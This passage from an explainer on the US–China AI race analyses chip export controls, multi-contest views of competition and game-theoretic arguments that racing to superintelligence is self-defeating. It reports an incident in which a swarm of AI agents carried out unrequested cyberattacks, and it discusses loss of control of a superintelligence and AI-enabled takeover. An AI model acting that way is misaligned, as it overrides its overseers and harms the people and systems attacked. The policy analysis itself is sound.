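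Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that whose chip runs a model is not what matters. He adds that Chinese chipmakers will not offer real competition for a long time, because they can produce so few chips while everyone is short of compute. The shortage also weakens the argument about revenue. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's absence from China doesn't bring Huawei more sales, though it may let Huawei charge more.

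Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China worry about what happens once Chinese factories can make more chips. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* explains that without Nvidia, large companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have to buy from Huawei and other local suppliers, which can invest the money in research and new factories and improve their chips. Export controls might therefore preserve the American lead in compute for some years while increasing the revenue of the Chinese chipmakers that eventually end it.

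Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls, and that those programmes haven't brought China close to the American level. This is a fair answer to the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, but it doesn't show that they don't affect its pace. It is also a problem for Nvidia's side, because if Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington does, selling it American chips won't stop it from developing them.

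The two sides are also thinking about different periods. A ban reduces China's supply of compute almost at once, while a protected home market may take many years to produce a strong competitor. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it has reason to care most about the next two years, while Sacks's test applied to 2030. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should worry more about what Chinese developers could do with Nvidia's chips now than about what Huawei could become in the 2030s, and the reverse is true for someone who expects AI to advance slowly.

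Critics sometimes attribute export controls to the belief in a single decisive victory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common narrative among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever reaches something like AGI wins. It traces the controls largely to two sources, one of which is "compute governance", the idea of managing AI by controlling access to computing power. But Anthropic's paper supports the same controls without assuming a decisive victory, so refuting that assumption wouldn't settle whether to keep them.

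### American chip policy in December 2026

American policy now combines parts of both approaches. The US government promotes American AI in most of the world and withholds the best chips from China, but it lets companies apply for licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip. In November 2026 it also restricted China's access to American chips in other countries' data centres.

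The Biden administration introduced the controls in 2022. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following month, the Commerce Department began to judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of refusing them by default. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures, from a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), count approvals, not completed sales.

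Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for China's permission to enter the mainland. The restrictions are awkward for supporters of selling, because Nvidia can't make China dependent on chips that Beijing keeps out. But they fit Krishnan's claim that American imports hurt Huawei, which would give Beijing a reason to limit them.

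The November rule closed a gap in the controls, which had covered chip sales but not access to chips over the internet. Chinese companies could therefore rent banned chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that did so before the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

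The same rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Sacks had opposed that system because it limited the spread of American chips abroad. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the new rule with a promise to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while protecting technology that could threaten national security.

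Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the sale of older chips to China needed no further restrictions. Senators of both parties are less satisfied. At the hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". He also said that "there will be a winner", which contradicts Anthropic's picture of an endless contest, and that the race "is not simply about market share", which is the White House's measure of success (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

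Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang acknowledged smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the controls. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Whether a larger lead makes agreement easier

Anthropic argues that restricting China would also help the two countries cooperate on safety. It expects talks to go best when the United States has a large lead in capability, because the lead would give Washington something to bargain with. It adds that in a close contest, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Amodei had defended controls similarly after the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek, telling Jordan Schneider that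 supporting them and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed".

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks no one had asked for. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He also wanted the American government to keep advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

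The combination makes sense if the democracies have to slow down alone. Suppose American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed. The Americans would give up six months of progress, which would wipe out a six-month lead but leave 12 months of an 18-month one. Controls that slowed the Chinese companies would preserve more of the lead. A larger lead therefore lets the United States be careful with less risk of falling behind, whatever China does, provided that Washington uses the lead to slow down and doesn't try to extend it.

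An agreement, however, requires China to want it too. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would stay roughly the same, so the further behind China was, the worse the agreement would look to Beijing. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

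These reactions are weak evidence about what China would accept in private. Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy, and the researchers were speaking to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Beijing may have revealed more by keeping out H200 chips that Washington had already approved, since access to American chips is one of the most obvious things Washington could offer in a negotiation. Beijing might still bargain for better chips, but it seems willing to give up some compute now to depend less on the United States.

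The history of nuclear arms control only partly supports Anthropic's claim. The Soviet Union rejected international control while only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. But they agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, when the Soviet economy was falling behind. A weaker country may accept limits because it can't afford to keep competing, or refuse them because it doesn't want to make its weakness permanent.

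A large lead would probably help most if the United States were prepared to trade some of it away, for example by relaxing controls in return for limits on AI development that inspectors could verify. Anthropic's paper mentions using the hoped-for lead as leverage but doesn't specify which controls Washington should be willing to give up.

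## The case that there are several contests and no overall winner

Anthropic wants the United States to be far ahead in models, and Sacks wants American technology to run most of the world's AI. A country could achieve one of these aims and fail at the other. Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation made this the basis of "The Real AI Race", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025. They argued that the United States and China are in at least five contests, and that reaching AGI first would win only one of them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, summarise the five:

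| Contest | What a country is trying to do | Kahl and Mitre's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Build the most capable models and, eventually, AGI | The United States leads by months |
| National security | Get new models into the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slow procurement holds the Pentagon back; Beijing can direct companies to share technology with the military |
| Economy | Use AI in every industry and cope with lost jobs | The United States is strong in software, China in manufacturing |
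| World supply | Provide the chips, data centres, models and standards that other countries use | American companies concentrate on wealthy countries; China is moving into poorer ones |
| "Race to the bottom" | Avoid a disaster caused by cutting corners on safety | Both countries can lose |

The last row describes a danger the two countries share, which leaves four contests that one of them could win. Each needs its own policy. For example, export controls may lengthen the American lead in models, but they don't put robots in American factories. Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants to do that.

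The chance that one country wins everything depends on how closely the contests are linked. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of winning each of the four contests. If the results are independent, it wins all four about 13% of the time, China wins all four about 3% of the time, and each wins at least one in the other 84% of cases. But if the winner of the first contest always wins the other three, one country always wins all four. Kahl and Mitre think the links are fairly weak. They argue that as frontier models become easier to obtain, success will depend on who uses them best.

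### Asymmetric bipolarity

In January 2026 Kahl turned this framework into a forecast. His Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* predicts an "asymmetric" bipolarity, meaning two leading AI powers with different strengths. American companies would stay ahead in advanced AI services, such as assistants that write and test software. Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure.

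Kahl argues that many buyers had little reason to pay more for the best American models. Those models are better at hard tasks, but the difference was already marginal for translating documents or answering customers' questions. American companies' main advantage was that they had about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies. That lets them serve many more customers with larger models, but it does less to help a country that has fallen behind in manufacturing.

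The forecast also extends an existing division of labour. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kahl said the United States dominates global services such as finance, while China dominates industrial production. He said AI could "supercharge both of those trends".

Kahl thought Trump's decision to sell China the H200 chip made this outcome more likely, because it would give Chinese companies enough compute to spread their technology. Beijing has since restricted imports of the chip, which weakens that part of his argument. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the H200, since China was strong in manufacturing long before the chip existed.

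Two powers with different strengths need not be equally powerful. AI services might turn out to be worth far more than better factories, or a long war might make factories worth more than anything else. Kahl offers no way to combine the contests into an overall result, and doubts that policymakers in Washington agree on what they are competing for. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, wants to contain China until its system collapses, as the Soviet Union's did. Kahl considers that infeasible and probably reckless. He would settle for an America that remains secure, prosperous and in control of its own future, which is possible even if China does very well.

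In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin distinguishes four contests by their rules: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race based on secrecy, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that never ends and depends on how many people adopt each system. Graylin thinks the United States puts too much into the first two while China increasingly pursues the others, which bring more lasting value. His argument depends on the assumption that a lead in models brings no durable advantage, which believers in an intelligence explosion would reject.

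### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from history that using a technology can matter more than inventing it. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. These technologies keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and work together with other new technologies.

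According to the older "leading sector" theory, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, such as chemicals, and collecting profits that rivals can't. Ding objects that no country can corner all the innovations in something as broad as electricity. The large gains come when thousands of ordinary businesses use such a technology to become more productive, so power shifts towards the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that this takes education and training that give many people the relevant engineering skills, because a few brilliant inventors are not enough.

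Each of the book's historical cases sets the two theories against each other:

- In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain gained from spreading machinery across many industries, and not just from its dominance in textiles. It had a large class of mechanical engineers, many of whom learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts much more widely.
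- In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Instead, its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s while American businesses computerised.

Japan is the most revealing case because Ding can separate the industries that made information technology from those that used it. Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in the industries that made it, but Japan fell far behind in those that used it heavily. That gap is hard to explain with the leading-sector theory, because Japan kept up in the sector that was supposed to matter. Ding also tests statistically, across a larger group of countries, whether those with more software engineering education computerised faster.

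*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers find his history persuasive but question its use as a guide to the future. David Kang argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, while China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its total output. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both. Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%, compared with about 65% for China's total output now.

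Daniel Drezner's objection is harder to answer. People can recognise a general-purpose technology with confidence only after it has spread, which may take decades, so the theory gives governments little help when they have to choose. AI looks like a good candidate for such a technology because it already has so many uses. But the theory rests on a few industrial revolutions, and each of them left rivals plenty of time to respond.

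Kahl and Ding both stress adoption, but they disagree about who is better at it. Kahl sees China's robots and automated factories as a serious advantage. Ding expected the United States to do better because AI skills are more widespread in its economy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's limited use of earlier information technologies, its regulatory obstacles and its shortage of skilled workers. He also thinks central direction works for high-speed rail but not for a technology that millions of small businesses must adapt to their own needs.

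On this view, electric vehicles are a leading sector. AI is changing how companies make and run them, but they aren't changing AI. Robots are harder to classify because they could spread through most industries that handle physical goods. By the test Ding applied to Japan, China will have avoided Japan's mistake if AI raises productivity in Chinese shops, hospitals and small workshops as well as in electronics and car factories.

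### What China says it wants

Chinese policy documents mostly treat AI as a way to raise productivity. The State Council's 2017 plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI in fields such as science, industry, consumer products and public services. The 2025 plan sets a target penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no deadline for AGI.

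Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *The Race for Global Domination in AI*, says Americans hope AGI will bring an advantage across the economy and the military, while China wants "a conventional, meaningful boost" to productivity. An article in American Affairs also finds that senior Chinese figures think about AI's potential quite differently from Americans who imagine a sprint to AGI.

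Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in these documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Both companies have helped keep Chinese models within months of American ones, so they have some means of pursuing these goals.

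China's emphasis on practical uses may also come from necessity. The journalist Qiu Bing argues in *同题异解* (roughly, "Same Question, Different Answers", 2026) that Chinese companies chose open-weight models because they had less compute and weaker brands than their American rivals. The companies then won users abroad with low prices and models that customers could run themselves. If the chip shortage ended, they might put more effort into frontier models.

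Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are better evidence of what it expects than its slogans are. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would have a strong reason to take every good chip it could get. Turning chips away makes more sense if it expects a long competition. Still, Beijing could have a secret project or change its mind after a breakthrough.

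American companies have had their own reasons to emphasise a Chinese threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. His example was facial recognition, which has little to do with AGI. A self-interested warning can still be true, but this history is a reason to check claims about China's aims against what China does.

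China could also reach superintelligence without seeking it. A company that keeps improving its models to run factories and write software may develop many of the abilities an AGI project would aim for. China's aims affect how much risk it will take for an early lead, but they don't determine how much such a lead would be worth.

China's priorities are easiest to see in robotics. In 2024, Chinese factories installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as American factories did, or roughly twice as many per person, since China has about four times as many people. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figures measure automation better than they measure AI adoption. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that an American think tank that did ask companies about AI in the physical world was impressed with China.

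### How many people use AI

Estimates of how many people use AI differ so much that some put the United States ahead and others China. Microsoft's November 2025 report estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI, figures repeated in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft's estimate for the United States rose to 28.3% in the second half of 2025 (Microsoft, 2026) and 31.3% in early 2026 (Microsoft, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026).

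The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body, gives much higher figures for China. It counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). By December the count had reached 602 million, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

| Country | Period | Share using generative AI | Estimate by |
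|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report of November 2025 | 26.3% of people aged 15–64 | Microsoft |
| China | Report of November 2025 | 15.4% of people aged 15–64 | Microsoft |
| United States | Second half of 2025 | 28.3% of people aged 15–64 | Microsoft |
| United States | First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% of people aged 15–64 | Microsoft |
| China | June 2025 | 36.5% of the population | CNNIC |
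| China | December 2025 | 42.8% of the population | CNNIC |

Microsoft's 15.4% would be about 150 million people, less than a third of CNNIC's count for June 2025. The difference in age range can't explain a gap that large. Microsoft starts from anonymous activity on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for people who use other devices. Windows activity is a weak starting point for China, where many people go online mainly by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that its coverage is limited in parts of China.

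CNNIC's figure is probably closer to the true number of Chinese people who have used generative AI, but it comes from a government that is promoting the technology. It also more than doubled in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek became popular, so it may include many people who had only tried a chatbot. CNNIC and Microsoft don't measure the same thing, so although CNNIC's figure is higher than Microsoft's figure for the United States, this doesn't show that China is ahead.

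Microsoft's figures do show that a country can lead in inventing AI without leading in its use. The United States leads in frontier models but ranked only 21st in use in early 2026, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. The Emirates' lead doesn't make it a great power, and Ding's theory doesn't imply that it should. That theory is about whether businesses throughout a large economy become more productive, and a count of chatbot users doesn't measure that.

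### Whether the first contest could decide the others

The case for several contests would fail if AI became so capable that whoever had the best model could win all of them. In the history Ding describes, countries had to train engineers before they could use a new technology widely. AGI could do the engineers' work itself, including adapting its own software to each business, designing factories, programming robots and helping ministries use all of this. The country that invented AGI first might then also be the first to adopt it widely.

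Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in their review of Ding's book, asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because its "self-replication" could drive its spread. Even China's lead in robotics may depend on better models. Zhou reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects explosive growth only after breakthroughs in the software that controls robots. If an American company made those breakthroughs and kept them secret, China's factories would be a smaller advantage than they now appear.

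Defenders of the several-contests view can reply that China would soon have similar AI. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the technology analyst Dan Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. The value of such a lead depends on how long adoption takes. Suppose the lead is eight months, and China can put a new model to use throughout its economy in 10% less time than the United States. If adoption takes the United States ten years, China saves a year and finishes first, despite starting eight months late. If AI cuts the process to one year, China saves only about five weeks, which is less than the American lead, so the United States finishes first.

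Manufacturing will be harder to speed up than other parts of adoption. AI could eventually direct robots to build new factories, but the country with more robots and factories would have a head start in that too. In a passage the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang says the United States should expand its power supply and revive its manufacturing, or China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

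Institutions cause delays too. The Pentagon's purchasing rules won't change just because AI models improve, and workers who expect to lose their jobs may resist. Kahl thinks Beijing, with an ageing population, is more comfortable with automation than Washington is. But a government that saw its rival pulling ahead might override these obstacles, so past delays are an uncertain guide to what would happen in an emergency.

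Having the better model will probably start to decide some contests sooner than others. A company can deliver new software over the internet within days, so advanced services and cyber operations already depend closely on who has the best AI. Manufacturing depends on this much less, because factories take years to build and equip. Until AI can greatly shorten that work, the United States could keep winning where software is enough while China keeps its advantage in manufacturing, much as Kahl forecast.

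## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions supposed to justify a race make racing far too dangerous. These assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every state without it, and that governments know this. The paper accepts both, whereas another way to argue against a race is to doubt that a single advance in AI would decide everything.

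Their argument applies only to a race for superintelligence, and they have no objection to a country trying to keep a general technological lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

To benefit from winning the race, a state would have to avoid a war, keep control of its superintelligence, and stop whoever runs the system from seizing power at home.

War is a danger because a system that cancelled China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would threaten the survival of the Chinese state. Beijing would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this:

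- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project that needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers is hard to hide.
- China might hold back because it expects to win. But that requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

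Better security wouldn't solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, the United States gains little by racing, and if they can't, Beijing has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it becomes both worse and more likely. It would be worse because an AI able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because the AI would probably have to improve very quickly to outclass rival countries' AI, which makes it harder to control. They don't estimate how likely people are to lose control.

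The third danger is a coup in America, which is a problem for people who want America to win in order to protect democracy. A company, project leader or security agency that controlled such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Racing adds to the danger by encouraging haste and secrecy, which make public oversight harder. Even an AI too weak to disarm China might help a small group take over the country that built it.

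### Whether rivals would attack first

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought such wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause one. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

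They don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think one would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily during an AI race.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players had already accepted that transformative AI matters. Real leaders may not accept this until late, so the risk of war may stay low for years and then rise quickly. Their scepticism wouldn't make a race safe in the meantime, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, leaders who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the risk of losing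 control of it.

### How rivalry erodes safety

The claim that competitors neglect safety has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

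score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the contest is winner-take-all.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

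s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If *e* falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
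|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger µ, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners. More teams usually raise the risk. Surprisingly, it is dangerous for every team to know the others' capabilities, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. If enmity (*e*) is 1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If it is 0.6 ahead, the chance falls to 40%. This supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead leaves more room for caution.

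These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows µ for real AI. The model also leaves out agreements between the teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use them to escape the worst outcomes. Its finding that knowing rivals' strength can be dangerous therefore isn't a good argument against inspections, which would check whether a rival was keeping a promise.

People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both as subjects and as tools, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace of AI, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

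People could lose control even if safety research succeeds. Making AI do what its designers intend would prevent a takeover by AI with other goals, but it wouldn't by itself prevent malicious use, a preventive war, or a series of shocks that breaks down social institutions. It also wouldn't by itself stop organisations that rely more on AI from outcompeting those that rely on it less, gradually transferring power to AI. That transfer could leave no human winner even if every AI followed its instructions.

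### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables

The usual explanation for why two countries would race despite the danger is that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs of this kind and revise them in three steps. The figures are one country's payoffs.

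| Outcome | Advocates' view | Adding the dangers of a mutual race | Doubting a decisive advantage | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the advocates' view, a country that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. If the payoff when both race is 1 instead of 2, that outcome is worse, but each country should still race because 1 is better than 0.

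Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being first might not bring a decisive advantage. They write that racing is now "no longer the dominant strategy", which is true only in the strict sense. A country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore weakly dominant (never worse and sometimes better), so a country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

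The last revision raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and perhaps of war. This creates a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Here, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one-third. Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game with payoffs of 2 for racing alone, 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Their payoffs lower the required chance to one-ninth, and they conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation sensible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying much on the numbers beyond how they rank the outcomes, so these fractions only illustrate that two countries need less trust in each other when they gain more from mutual restraint.

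Advocates of racing dispute the order of the payoffs. If racing while the other side holds back were worth 6, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, even with mutual restraint worth 5. Someone who thinks a lone winner could control its AI and use the advantage well has no reason to accept the final table.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a country to pause for safety rather than race. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none and doesn't rule out winning later. Suppose two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then imply that a country should pause alongside its rival if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. For it to pause while its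 rival races, a catastrophe would have to be about nine times as bad as winning would be good. But if the loser got 80% of the winner's payoff, a country should pause whatever its rival did, as long as a catastrophe would be at least about as bad as winning would be good. In this model, countries race in large part because they believe the winner takes everything.

### If the rival races anyway

The main reply to these arguments is that a country can choose restraint only for itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion toward superintelligence.

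Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply succeeds. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares mainly about its own survival will therefore build the system. It would stop instead if inspections brought the chance of China going ahead below 10%, or if new evidence raised the chance of losing control above 20%.

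Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They say this certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. If the payoff for mutual restraint is only 3, their case depends on restraint having this large effect. For example, if China is 20% likely to hold back when the United States races, American restraint would have to raise that chance to at least 47% to be worthwhile. If the payoff is 5, raising it to 28% is enough.

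Their evidence, from 2025, is that neither country was really racing yet. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between the two countries, and companies published many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. But if China still isn't racing after years of American talk about winning, the talk hasn't provoked it much, and American restraint can achieve less. If China were 80% likely to hold back even when the United States raced, American restraint would have to raise that chance to 87% to be the better choice in the version where mutual restraint is worth 3.

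No country has stopped its frontier AI companies to see what its rival would do, so the claim is untested. The claim is more plausible for governments than for companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek compete for customers as well as for their country, and an American pause would give them a chance to catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this danger "subversion", in which a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In one example from its model, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries follow the same policy, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

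The reply that a rival will race anyway also assumes that joining the race adds little danger. This is doubtful for the leading country. If the United States is several months ahead, the first superintelligence will probably be American, and its safety will depend mostly on what Americans do.

Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to gain a long lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war without doing more damage than Americans would tolerate. The plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

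Mutual restraint would require each side to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid this problem, because the largest data centres are easy to spot and a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. The second reason is doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence build their most capable models as commercial products. Inspectors would therefore have to judge how capable a model is allowed to become, as well as find the data centres.

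Countries can help each other in some ways without an agreement. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish ways of preventing that. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

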